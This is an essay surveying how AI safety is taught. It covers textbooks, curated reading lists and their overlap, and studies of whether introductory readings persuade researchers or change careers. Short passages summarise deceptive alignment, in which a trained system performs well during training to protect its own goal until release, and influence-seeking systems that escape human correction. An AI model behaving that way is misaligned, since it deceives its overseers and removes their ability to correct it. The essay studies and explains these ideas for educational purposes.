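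*AI Safety Strategies Landscape*, a draft chapter, appeared on the Alignment Forum, where the people whose ideas it summarised could correct it. The chapter credits at least one informal source in its text, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, for material he had compiled. Grey, Segerie and colleagues (2024) released the finished work in *AI Safety Atlas* under the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), with money from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Segerie is active on the forums as well as in academia, and two of his posts were among the best of LessWrong in 2023, according to a later proposal on Manifund, also titled *AI Safety Atlas*.

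According to CeSIA's *AI Safety ATLAS*, ENS and the University of British Columbia (UBC) are using the material in formal courses. The book began at ENS, so its use at UBC would be better evidence that it has spread. However, the page's testimonial from UBC comes from an unnamed "AI Safety Lead", who could be a lecturer or a member of a student group.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) announced Hendrycks's textbook as a free online book, with a print edition to follow from Taylor & Francis and an online course from July to October 2024. The Center argued that safety is more than a machine-learning problem and wrote for people in many disciplines, a much wider readership than Hendrycks intended for his 2021 agenda. The course ends with four weeks of projects, and the topics of the prize-winning projects in *Featured Projects* range from adversarial attacks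 to whether China could centralise its computing power by 2030.

The two books cover similar problems but use different names for several of them. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* opens with catastrophic risks, which it divides into malicious use, an AI race, organisational failures and "rogue AIs", and then explains how AI works. Its technical chapter on individual systems returns to the four headings of the 2021 agenda. The French authors kept closer to AGISF's terms. They planned chapters on reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation, and CeSIA quotes a researcher who was grateful for their explanation of deceptive alignment.

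Credit also shifts to the textbook when a post becomes part of a chapter. *AI Safety Atlas* asks readers to cite Grey, Segerie and colleagues, as is normal for a textbook. A student who does so will credit the book for an idea that first appeared in a forum post, and the post will get even fewer citations.

The Fields Institute's *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course* (2026) is a mathematics course now under way at Toronto, running from September to December 2026. Its suggested readings are Hendrycks's textbook, the curriculum of another training programme, and lecture notes by Grosse, Barak and Lionel Levine of Cornell, with none of the original papers or posts. Week 6 covers the logit lens, which students can learn to use without finding out that it came from LessWrong.

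## Which works became standard reading, and which were left out

Students on the Toronto mathematics course can learn alignment from a textbook and lecture notes. Most people who entered the field earlier read posts and papers selected by a curator. If curators with different readers kept choosing the same works, those works form a canon that people therefore expect newcomers to know.

### A test that counts curators

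A better test of whether a work became standard reading is whether at least three curators, each choosing for their own readers, required it, and whether later guides assume readers know it. Counting appearances on lists is misleading, because a text in five versions of one curriculum may have been chosen by only one curator.

The four curators compared here had different readers in mind. Ngo chose texts for newcomers, first in the late-2021 version of AGISF and then in the revised *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* of 2022. MATS chose texts for participants in its winter 2023–24 research programme. Its reviewers had found the previous intake much better at planning their research than at explaining how it would help, so Ronny Fernandez compiled readings on strategy for weekly discussions. 80,000 Hours' *11 essential readings on AI safety, risk, and alignment*, published in 2025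 and updated since, is for general readers. Redwood Research's *AI Futurism Reading List* comes from a reading group that the non-profit ran in 2026 for fellows working on strategy.

In the table, "core" means the curator did not mark the text as optional, and "n/a" means the text is newer than the list.

| Work | Type and place | Ngo 2021 | Ngo 2022 | MATS 2024 | 80,000 Hours 2025 | Redwood 2026 |
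|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) | Forum post | Core | Core | Core | – | Core |
| *The Most Important Century* (Karnofsky, 2021) | Series on a personal blog | Core (one part) | Core (same part) | Core (another part) | Core (whole series) | – |
| *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) | Forum sequence and preprint | Core | Optional | Core (another part) | – | – |
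| *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) | Report | Core | Optional | – | Core | – |
| *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) | Book | Core (ch. 7) | Core (ch. 7) | Core (ch. 6) | – | – |
| *AI alignment landscape* (Christiano, 2020) | Recorded talk | Core | Core | Core | – | – |
| *The vulnerable world hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) | Journal article | Core | – | Core | – | – |
| *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) | Forum sequence | Core | Core | – | – | – |
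| *Specification gaming* (Krakovna and colleagues, 2020) | Company blog post | Core | Core | – | – | – |
| *Deep RL from human preferences* (Christiano and colleagues, 2017) | Conference paper and company blog post | Core | Core | – | – | – |
| *Embedded agents* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) | Institute blog and forum post | Core | Core (part 1) | – | – | – |
| *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) | Report | n/a | n/a | Core | – | Core |
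| *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) | Essays on their own website | n/a | n/a | n/a | Core | Core (three essays) |
| *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) | Scenario on its own website | n/a | n/a | n/a | Core | Core |

Christiano's talk appears on the MATS list as *Current Work In AI Alignment*, which seems to be the same talk under another title.

*What failure looks like* is the only single text that passes the first half of the test. Three curators also assigned material from Karnofsky's series, but each made a different selection. Ngo assigned an instalment on forecasting AI from the computation that brains perform, MATS assigned one on what kind of AI to forecast, and 80,000 Hours assigned the whole series.

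Ngo's late-2021 curriculum had 26 core works after the introduction to machine learning. This count treats two assigned parts of the same work as one and leaves out a slot on inverse reinforcement learning, where the text depended on what participants already knew. Seven of the 26 also appear in some form on the MATS, 80,000 Hours or Redwood lists. The other 19 include Ngo's own sequence and all the papers on learning from human feedback. One of those papers, *Deep RL from human preferences*, is among the four that academics called canonical in 2026. The academic and forum canons therefore overlap very little.

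A curator may leave a text off a later list because readers are expected to know it already. MATS expected its average scholar to have completed BlueDot's alignment course, so Fernandez had little reason to repeat the course's readings. In *Alignment 201 curriculum*, Ngo (2022) likewise assumed that readers of his follow-up course had taken the first. The course as a whole therefore became assumed background more clearly than most of its readings became regular entries on later lists.

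People may have assumed familiarity with the ideas more than with the texts. A commenter on *How educational courses help build fields* sketched a course for people who had been around the field for a while. The commenter would have assumed that participants knew about outer and inner alignment and instrumental convergence, but named no text they should have read.

The texts changed quickly. The *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, adapted from an earlier AGISF syllabus, has 20 required works, and nine of them were still core in AGISF's late 2021 syllabus. For the 2022 version, Ngo removed seven of the 26 works from the core, making six optional and dropping *The vulnerable world hypothesis* altogether.

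### Why these works suited a course

*What failure looks like* describes two ways AI could go badly without a sudden takeover by a single machine. In one, AI systems become very good at achieving whatever people can measure, and society gradually loses its ability to pursue things that are harder to measure. In the other, training produces systems that seek influence, and these cause a disaster once people can no longer correct them.

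Estimates of the post's reading time range from 10 to 20 minutes, and it gives a group plenty to argue about. Ngo asked participants to compare influence-seeking systems with profit-seeking companies and to say what stops companies from doing catastrophic harm. MATS asked whether getting a lot of anything measurable would really be bad. Fernandez told scholars who already knew the post that it might be worth rereading because it seemed "pretty fundamental" to him.

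*Risks from Learned Optimization* is more technical. Training searches through possible systems and keeps those that score well on an objective. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the resulting system may also search for good actions, using an objective of its own. The two objectives can favour the same actions throughout training and different ones afterwards. A facilitator repeats the usual analogy with evolution in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*. Evolution favoured people who had many children, but people pursue happiness and sometimes choose to have none. In the worst case, a system would understand that it was in training and score well only to protect its own goal until after release.

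Courses could use this work because it named ideas that are hard to discuss without names, and because its parts make sense on their own. Ngo assigned the introduction and the part on deception in 2021, while MATS chose a 15-minute part on the inner alignment problem. But this forum sequence had no experiments. In 2022 Ngo replaced it with *Goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning*, a paper by Langosco and colleagues that gave experimental evidence for an idea the sequence had introduced. In one experiment, a program learned to play a game in which the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often ran to the right and ignored it.

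*AGI safety from first principles* divides the case for concern into steps: people will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, these systems will pursue large-scale goals, those goals will conflict with human ones, and the systems will therefore gain control of humanity's future. A course can assign the steps separately, as Ngo did in 2022, when he used the opening sections in week 1 and the section on control in week 3.

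Only Ngo and the curators who copied his course required this sequence. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Filan (2022) introduced Ngo as the course's designer and then interviewed him about the argument. Ngo's own text naturally fit the course he designed, so its inclusion in AGISF is weak evidence of what other curators thought of it.

In his report on power-seeking, Carlsmith also argues in steps, but he gives each one a probability. The first step is whether people will be able to build advanced, goal-directed systems by 2070, and the last is whether those systems gaining power would be an existential catastrophe. Each of the six probabilities is conditional on the steps before it, and multiplying them gave him a risk of about 5 per cent, which he later raised to more than 10 per cent. Readers who disagree can say which step they doubt and work out how much that changes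 the overall risk.

80,000 Hours chose Carlsmith's work because it sets out the whole argument, and lists a version from 2023. Ngo assigned AGISF participants only the sections on timelines and incentives, which cover the first two steps of that argument.

### How headings and order frame the subject

Ngo moved away from the forum's terms in both his readings and his headings. Week 5 was called "Decomposing tasks for outer alignment" in late 2021 and "Decomposing tasks for better supervision" in 2022. In 2022 he also began introducing the two main problems as reward misspecification and goal misgeneralization, with the older names in brackets. By early 2023 the new terms were the titles of weeks 2 and 3.

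The older terms remained in use elsewhere. MAIA's reading group at MIT, for example, used them as the titles of consecutive weeks. Such titles suggest that alignment consists of two problems and that solving both would be enough. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, disputes this in a post, arguing in its title that the distinction turns one hard problem into "two extremely hard problems".

Other curators presented the distinction as open to debate. MATS paired Turner's post with the part of *Risks from Learned Optimization* it argued against, and asked whether the framing was useful. BlueDot used its own essay, Jones's *What is AI Alignment?*, which defines the two terms and then covers criticisms of the split. That is better than using the distinction only as a heading, but students who learn a distinction before the objections to it will probably keep thinking in its terms.

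BlueDot's March 2024 course named most of its technical sessions after methods, such as learning from human feedback, scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge directly) and mechanistic interpretability. A list of methods makes the field look orderly and practical, but participants can lose track of which problem each method is supposed to solve.

The order of readings also affects how people feel about the subject. A participant in BlueDot's late 2024 course found Holden Karnofsky's account of how people could stumble into an AI catastrophe depressingly realistic. The participant then read *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on the benefits of AI by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and "stepped away from the abyss", according to *Blue Dot AI Alignment Course* (2024). Both readings are also on the 80,000 Hours list, Karnofsky's as part of his series.

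A course can also lose a premise unintentionally when a reading is removed. Ngo assigned Carlsmith's report because removing Shah's forum post *Will humans build goal-directed agents?* from the core readings had left a gap. The participant who pointed out the gap had not found the post convincing and did not ask for it back, but thought the course should still raise the question. The participant thought popular introductions by Tim Urban and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky took the answer for granted.

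Ngo's fix lasted about a year. In the 2022 version, Carlsmith's report was optional, and the core reading closest to the question was a new paper by Ngo on how such goals might arise in deep learning. Newcomers can't easily notice a missing premise of this kind because they haven't read the text that would have led them to question it. The person who noticed had taken the course when it still included such a text.

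### What the courses left out

Agent foundations shrank with each revision of AGISF. In late 2021 it had two core readings totalling 55 minutes. In 2022 the reading took 25 to 30 minutes, and Ngo warned participants that researchers disagreed about how relevant this work was to deep learning systems. In early 2023 groups could choose it instead of governance, and at least one did, against its facilitator's preference. BlueDot's 2024 courses left it out, and *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a participant's account, does not list it among the units.

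Shah had also covered little of this research in his newsletter because he found it hard to understand, so a reader who relied on both guides could have learned very little about it. The two curators had different reasons, but Ngo had been one of Shah's first contributors, and they may have agreed about which work was promising.

Jones explained BlueDot's omissions in a post of December 2024, which Longterm Wiki's *Not Covered* summarises and partly reproduces. An eight-week, part-time course, he wrote, could not cover everything in such a fast-moving field. He briefly introduced three areas that the October course had left out:

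- **Agent foundations** differs from most of the course, which Jones said had dealt with fairly empirical work on today's neural networks. He added that it was unclear whether people would go on building AI with similar technology.
- **Developmental interpretability** studies how the structure of a model changes during training. It looks for distinct phases, much as developmental biologists do in embryos, whereas mechanistic interpretability examines the model's parts.
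- **Shard theory** holds that many separate influences, each active in certain contexts, drive a system trained by rewards, and that such a system does not simply follow a specified goal.

Limited time doesn't explain why BlueDot left out these three in particular. A preference for empirical work explains the omission of agent foundations. It is a poor explanation for the omission of developmental interpretability, which studies real networks, but that field was new in 2024 and probably had few introductory texts.

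Shard theory is the most consequential omission from BlueDot's course, because it questions the idea that AI systems pursue single goals, and much of the course depended on that idea. Turner, who helped develop shard theory, also wrote the critique of outer and inner alignment on the MATS list.

Other subjects lost their place in the core material with less explanation. Ngo's late-2021 course had a core slot on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system works out people's goals from their behaviour. He also described a cooperative version, in which the person helps the system learn. This was a main line of research at CHAI. In the 2022 course, the paper on the cooperative version was the last of that week's optional readings. Ngo noted that the case for using such methods on tasks people cannot evaluate depends on implausibly accurate models of human irrationality. Hendrycks's agenda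 for machine-learning researchers was also optional that year.

The later lists give more space to dissent. Fernandez included an essay on how AI regulation could increase the risk of extinction. 80,000 Hours lists Ege Erdil's case that AGI is decades away, and Redwood's optional readings include *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. Fernandez said he had tried to be somewhat impartial and had included material he disagreed with but that he or people he trusted had found helpful. Even so, a reader pointed out that he had left out a post on how various alignment plans avoid the hard parts of the problem, which the reader thought scholars should know about even if they disagreed with it.

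### Did everyone believe it because everyone had read it?

A small set of shared readings could create an information cascade, which was one reason Shah was wary of printing strong criticism. In 2019 he thought nearly everyone in the field read his newsletter, so people who had picked up an idea there might become too confident in it when they found that colleagues agreed.

Shah considered the risk small. He argued that the newsletter contained so much that some readers would always forget any particular idea, so only a big idea that he repeated often could dominate the field. His best example of such an idea was his general opposition to what he called the Bostrom/Yudkowsky paradigm, roughly the expectation that a superintelligence will pursue some fixed goal to extremes. Yet after a year of the newsletter, that paradigm still seemed quite common among researchers. He also said he would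 be very surprised if established researchers accepted a big idea solely because their colleagues did, though he conceded that they might give it too much weight.

This is decent evidence that the newsletter had not converted the field to Shah's view. It is weaker evidence about cascades in general, since the paradigm he opposed could have spread through an earlier cascade. Researchers who had all started with the same book and the same few essays would also have found their agreement reassuring.

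Shah's reasons apply much less well to a course. A newsletter mentions hundreds of works, usually once each, while AGISF gave everyone the same few dozen and made them discuss each one. Shah was also thinking of established researchers, whereas most people on an introductory course have no settled view. But a good facilitator can raise objections on the spot, a safeguard the newsletter lacked. Ngo told readers of his second curriculum not to assume a consensus on the usefulness of any research direction, and to develop their own views about which techniques might work for AGI.

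The table records what curators assigned, not what readers came to believe, so it is only indirect evidence about a cascade. The low overlap between curators is mildly reassuring, because a field dominated by one source would probably have produced more similar lists. But the curators had different purposes and wrote up to five years apart, so their lists would differ somewhat even if all four held the same beliefs.

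Some works recur because compilers copied existing lists. The *Technical AI Safety Reading List* gives all credit to the Cambridge syllabus and still requires Shah's post on goal-directed agents, which Ngo had made optional by late 2021. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) put Ngo's curriculum at the top of a page of ready-made courses, so organisers had little reason to compile their own. Recurrence in lists like these shows how widely Ngo's choices spread and is no further evidence of the works' merit.

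MATS looks more independent. Fernandez knew the earlier course, but he chose a different chapter of *Superintelligence*, a different part of *Risks from Learned Optimization* and a different instalment of Karnofsky's series. Someone copying a reading list would normally copy the excerpts too, so he evidently went back to the works, or at least knew them well enough to make his own selections.

The curators may still have shared a circle, knowing the same people and noticing the same writing. Five people (Christiano, Bostrom, Hubinger, Muehlhauser and Soares) are named first on 12 of Ngo's 26 core works from late 2021. Hubinger also helped teach the first round of the course. Redwood Research openly based its list on concepts that the compiler and colleagues regularly use, and 80,000 Hours chose the ideas it thought most influential. A text that already had a following in this circle was therefore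 more likely to get onto either list.

Some works probably recur because they are good. Ngo replaced *Risks from Learned Optimization* when a paper with experiments became available, which suggests he compared texts on their merits. Princeton's course also lists the older work, although it draws mostly on academic papers.

Better evidence would be easy to collect. Curators could record where they first came across each text, which would reveal most of the copying. Somebody could test for a shared circle by giving a large pool of anonymized texts to machine-learning lecturers with no connection to the forums and seeing whether they picked the same ones as the curators. Testing for a cascade would require asking participants about their beliefs before and after a course, and varying the readings between groups. BlueDot already sorts its participants into small groups every round, so half of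 the groups could read Turner's objection before they learned to divide alignment into outer and inner.

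## Measuring whether a guide helps its readers

Most of what curators knew about their readers came from people who had signed up. Those people could point out a confusing text but couldn't explain why an academic who had never heard of AGISF might stop reading after a page. In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns tried some introductory readings on randomly chosen machine-learning researchers. That summer Filan, the podcast host who interviewed Ngo, asked people in and around the alignment field which resources they had found useful. BlueDot later looked up the careers of everyone it had admitted to its 2022 alignment course.

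### What machine-learning researchers liked

*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) reports a pilot study of researchers who had papers at the 2021 editions of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the leading machine-learning conferences. The same group went through eight introductions to AI safety, and 28 to 30 of them rated each one on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. The scales ran from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. Participants had three and a half hours to go through and rate all the material, and could watch a talk or read its transcript.

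The numbers in this table are ranks, with 1 the highest. Gates and Burns did not rank Christiano's talk for agreement, and readings they grouped together share a rank.

| Reading, in overall order | Liking | Agreement | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt, *More is Different for AI* (introduction and three posts) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vael Gates, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* (talk) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
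| Sam Bowman, *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| John Schulman, *Frequent arguments about alignment* | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Paul Christiano, *Current work in AI Alignment* (talk) | 4 | – | 4 |
| Ajeya Cotra, *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Joe Carlsmith, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (talk) | 5 | 3 | 5 |

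The bottom of the table closely resembles the standard reading lists. More than one curator had required Christiano's talk and the report on which Carlsmith's talk is based. Gates and Burns thought both talks and Cotra's essay were great, and had heard others in effective altruism praise them. They concluded that such favourites may not work well for machine-learning researchers, who preferred technical pieces by people in their own field.

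In their written answers, participants repeatedly asked for empirical evidence and for the views of AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear or existential risk. These preferences are encouraging for Hendrycks's approach, especially since Steinhardt and Schulman were two of his three co-authors on the 2021 agenda. The agenda itself was not among the readings, though one commenter wondered how it would have done.

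The exact order is less reliable than it seems. On the liking scale, Steinhardt's posts averaged 5.7 and Gates's talk 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. A commenter calculated that if researchers in general liked the two equally, a gap at least this large would appear about 29 per cent of the time. That calculation treats the ratings as coming from two separate groups, but the same people rated both. A test that compares each person's two ratings would suit the data better and might find a clearer difference. Gates had looked for a way to analyse all three scales together, but gave up and presented summary statistics.

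The order of the readings may also have mattered. Everyone started with Russell and Bowman, followed by Steinhardt, then Carlsmith, Cotra, Christiano, Gates and Schulman. Steinhardt contrasts an engineering approach to AI safety, which starts from problems in existing systems, with a philosophical one, which uses thought experiments about very advanced systems. Participants read this just before they heard a philosopher argue about power-seeking AI, and some may have objected to philosophy partly because Steinhardt had just described it as a separate approach. Randomizing the order for each person would have dealt with this.

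Participants could also see who had written each piece. One commenter suggested swapping the names so that Cotra's essay appeared under the name of a well-known machine-learning researcher. Gates agreed that status probably mattered but did not expect to have the money, time or access to researchers to test it. The participants probably also knew that Gates, whose talk came second, was running the study and would be paying them. Gates replied that the participants had seemed quite happy to criticise.

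### Disliking the text or disliking the subject

Several commenters doubted that the ratings showed how well a text made the case for AI safety. One argued that Steinhardt's posts contain nothing explicit about existential risk and barely mention alignment, so they give a sceptic little to reject. The same commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read the posts and carry on as before, whereas someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment is a real research field and why some people expect a catastrophe. Another pointed out that an article unrelated to AI risk could have won.

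Distance from alignment and existential risk cannot fully explain the ratings, because Gates's talk covers both throughout and still came second. Bowman's piece, which argues openly for taking safety seriously, also did well. But Gates was reporting on interviews with about 100 AI researchers, so the audience heard its own objections discussed. The two pieces that commenters considered most direct about existential risk, by Cotra and Carlsmith, were rated lowest. The ratings could reflect a dislike of the conclusion, the style, or both. To separate these, readers would need to rate an empirical and a philosophical version of one argument, with the same conclusion.

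Gates accepted the objection, writing that the resources differed in content as well as presentation and that the write-up should have made more of this. People who do outreach disagree about how far researchers need to think in terms of existential risk to do useful alignment work, and whether the difference in content matters depends on that question. Gates had no data on what researchers came to think after different kinds of reading.

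The commenters also disagreed about what curators should do with such results. One thought that an uncontroversial introduction might make researchers more receptive to arguments about existential risk months later. Another found this alarming and wanted people to choose arguments because they are true, not because they are convincing. A similar complaint was that the study assumed the arguments were correct and looked only for better ways to present them, when many participants seemed to know the basic ideas and reject them. This seriously limits agreement as a measure of a guide's success, since low agreement can come from a bad explanation or from a clear explanation of a weak argument.

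### Readings that changed few minds

One commenter suggested asking researchers how much each reading had changed their minds. Field (2025) came close to this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, which surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Each then spent up to five minutes on a randomly chosen text and rated the statements again.

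There were four texts:

- **Stuart Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*,** which Gates and Burns had also used.
- **An extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*,** a vivid scenario set in the near future.
- **Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*,** an older warning that is mostly about other technologies.
- **A *WIRED* article on preventing the misuse of AI,** which mentions neither AGI nor existential risk and served as the comparison.

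Concern about AI risk rose slightly after the readings, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Aschenbrenner's scenario had about as little effect as the *WIRED* article. Participants rated Russell's text the most convincing of the four, so it did fairly well in both studies, but it did not measurably change how concerned they were.

Only 87 people got past the reading stage, or about 22 per text, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Five minutes is also very little compared with a course, and only about one in ten of the people Field emailed took part. The result gives some evidence about what to expect from sending a colleague a short article, but almost none about AGISF.

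Field also asked how well people knew certain terms, which gives a rough idea of how far the vocabulary of AI safety had spread. Among the academics, 30 per cent had at most heard of the alignment problem, compared with 63 per cent for scalable oversight and 70 per cent for instrumental convergence, which AGISF taught in week 2. People interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer, in which case academics in general know these terms even less well. Someone who doesn't know the term "instrumental convergence" may still have met the idea, though. About half of all the participants agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

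Field suggests from these figures that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with alignment research than from disagreement with it. The link is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, which would account for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. Causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to look up the literature.

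Conversations seem to have done better than short texts. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) analyses 97 interviews, each 40 to 60 minutes long, in which Gates presented arguments for concern to AI researchers and discussed the arguments with them. Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Fifty-one per cent reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said they had taken new action in their work because of the interview.

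These are self-reports to the person who had done the persuading, with no comparison group. An interviewer can also respond to whatever a particular researcher finds implausible, which a reading list cannot do. Still, the results suggest that asking readers about their plans may be a poor way to evaluate a guide, since none of the people who took a new action had said in the interview that they were interested in doing alignment research. A better predictor was whether people said they had changed their minds during the conversation, which correlated at 0.49 with reporting a lasting effect months later.

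Gates's interviews also come closest to showing how established academics react. Researchers who rejected the arguments had, on average, a lower h-index (a measure of how much others cite someone's work). Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more sympathetic. Gates ran many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some of these patterns may be due to chance. Sympathy did not predict which researchers would report lasting effects.

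When Gates asked researchers what would get them to work on alignment, they wanted to know about projects close to their existing interests and skills. Gates and Burns called for more collections of problems that machine-learning researchers could start on immediately. A curator writing for academics should probably spend more effort on such lists and less on finding the perfect introductory essay.

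### Which guides people in the field found useful

Filan ran his survey in June and July 2022, mainly to find out how useful his own podcast was. He listed 24 resources, including newsletters, books, podcasts, courses and conversations with researchers. Respondents rated the usefulness of each one they had spent more than 30 minutes on, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). They also rated how likely they were to recommend it to a friend entering the field and to a paid alignment researcher, on a scale where 3 meant 60 to 80 per cent and 4 meant anything higher. Filan had other people promote the survey so that his involvement would be less obvious and not affect the answers.

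He reported two figures for usefulness. One is the average rating. The other, total usefulness, is the average multiplied by the number of people who had used the resource:

total usefulness = average rating × number of users

Dividing the total by the average gives the number of users. Among people who spent some of their time on technical alignment problems, the Alignment Newsletter had a total of 42 and an average of 2.6, so about 16 of them had used it.

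Which guide looks better can depend on whether total or average usefulness scores are compared. Among people trying to move into alignment work, AGISF had a total score of 68 and an average of 3.2, which implies about 21 users. The newsletter had a higher total, 76, but an average of at most 2.7, which implies at least 28 users. The newsletter therefore reached more people in this group, although AGISF was more useful on average to those who used it.

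The average is more useful to someone deciding what to read. The total is more useful to a funder, but it depends heavily on where people heard about the survey. Neither figure accounts for the reader's time. AGISF took participants several hours a week, while someone could rate the newsletter after skimming a few issues.

Filan published averages only for the highest-rated resources in each group, so for the others the table can give only an upper limit.

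| | Alignment Newsletter | ML Safety Newsletter | AGISF |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average usefulness** | | | |
| All respondents | 2.5 or less | 2.5 or less | 3.0 |
| People trying to enter the field | 2.7 or less | 2.7 or less | 3.2 |
| People working on technical alignment problems | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Paid alignment researchers | 3.2 | 2.5 or less | 2.5 or less |
| **Likelihood of recommending** | | | |
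| Paid researchers, to peers | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.4 or less |
| Paid researchers, to newcomers | 2.8 or less | 2.8 or less | 3.7 |
| Newcomers, to newcomers | 2.6 or less | 2.6 or less | 3.7 |

Paid researchers saw the newsletters and the course as serving different people. They would recommend the course, AGISF, to almost any newcomer and the newsletters to one another. Newcomers agreed about the course. This division fits what Shah and Ngo had set out to do.

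Hendrycks started the ML Safety Newsletter for machine-learning researchers outside the field, but 109 of the 139 people who entered the survey said they were interested in alignment research. The agreement therefore does not show that the newsletter helped its intended readers. A high rating from paid alignment researchers mostly shows that people already in the field found it useful too.

The groups were also very small. Thirty respondents said they were paid to do technical alignment research, but at most about six of them rated the Alignment Newsletter, since their ratings added up to no more than 19 and averaged 3.2. Paid researchers gave the newsletter an average of 3.0 as a recommendation to peers, with a standard error of 0.5, so it could easily have ranked below the resources that came just after it.

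Filan also noted that people who take such a survey are not typical, and that those who rated a resource had chosen to spend time on it. Anyone who gave up on the newsletter after ten minutes because of the jargon did not rate it. The survey software also irrecoverably scrambled the answers of respondents who pressed the "back" button and changed a rating, which left usable ratings from 99 of the 139 entries. The lost entries may have come from unusually careful people, since they had gone back to correct something.

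Filan later doubted that the survey had changed much. He rarely saw anyone discuss it, and the only page he found linking to it was by someone who was deciding whether to fund his podcast and had paid the survey little attention. He thought it had mainly benefited him, because designing it taught him what to ask people in ordinary conversation. He came to prefer asking whether they had learned something from a resource, as well as whether they liked it.

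### How many careers the 2022 course changed

BlueDot's follow-up measured how many people went on to work on AI safety, which matters more to funders than ratings do. According to BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, the course received 450 applications, made 342 offers and cost roughly £440 per student. From the application forms, BlueDot estimated that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. Two years later, it looked up all 342 on LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs, and sent a survey in January 2024. It found 123 working on AI safety more or less full-time.

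The increase is 105 people (123 − 18), but BlueDot did not claim that the course caused all of it. Eighty-five of the 105 had already said in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. Based on their survey answers, BlueDot credits the course with helping them find suitable roles sooner and do better in them.

The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career and had either planned a different one or made no plans. BlueDot compared their January 2022 plans with what they had done since, read their survey answers, and judged that most would not have been working on AI safety without the course. In its conclusion, however, BlueDot counted all 20.

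The difference between these numbers is large when expressed as a cost. This table assumes the £440 applies to all 342 people, for a total of about £150,000.

| Way of counting | People | Share of the 342 | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working on AI safety at the follow-up | 123 | 36% | £1,220 |
| Increase since the start | 105 | 31% | £1,430 |
| Probably would not be there without the course | 20 | 6% | £7,520 |
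| The same, if "most" means only 11 of the 20 | 11 | 3% | £13,680 |

If the estimate is right, even the highest figure would be a low price for someone's career in the field. But BlueDot was assessing its own course, and it had to guess what 20 people would have done without it. ChatGPT came out between the applications and the follow-up, and the enormous rise in public interest in AI might have led some of the 20 to enter the field. The estimate could also be too low, since some of the 85 might have dropped their plans without encouragement.

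BlueDot Impact also admits that in 2022 it did not know who was doing the readings or coming to each session. The 342 are the people it offered a place, and some of the 123 may have attended very little. Counting everyone who got an offer is a sound way to avoid overstating the course's success, because the total includes people who dropped out. But this also means the follow-up cannot show whether Ngo's choice of readings contributed to the result. Participants may have gained just as much from meeting a facilitator who worked in the field, or from having the course on their CVs.

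BlueDot could have used the 108 applicants it turned down, out of 450, as a comparison group by looking up their careers in the same way. Rejected applicants were presumably less promising on average, so the comparison would make the course look more effective than it was. If they had still entered the field at nearly the same rate as participants, that would suggest the course had little effect.

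A fairer method compares only people just above and just below the cut-off, who should be similar, but one cohort is too small for this. If the true effect is the 6 percentage points that BlueDot's estimate implies, for example a rise from 30 to 36 per cent, detecting it reliably would take roughly 950 people on each side of the cut-off. BlueDot Impact has more than 10,000 alumni, so it could probably run this comparison by combining several rounds.

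### Evaluations since 2025

More recent evaluations have larger numbers, but their methods are hardly better. In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 talent programmes, most of them research fellowships, and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. Only two gave the response rate for the surveys they based their claims on.

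BlueDot was one of the 17. It advertises that 25 per cent of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but does not define an impactful role, say how many graduates it counted or explain how it got the figure. The 2022 follow-up was more informative on all three points. Readers cannot tell from the two figures whether the courses have improved.

A MATS survey from the third quarter of 2025 had 123 respondents. *Where do MATS alumni go?* cautions that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and that their accounts of the programme's effect on them are self-reported rather than controlled estimates. The same cautions apply to BlueDot's follow-up of 85 people.

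AI Safety Camp, a programme in which participants work on research projects together, paid outsiders to assess it. In *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin disclose that Yagudin and another director of their firm had attended the camp, and that its organisers could comment on the report before publication. The assessors still had more distance from the camp than BlueDot had from its own course, but they faced the same difficulty. The camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, and many of them might have gone into research without it.

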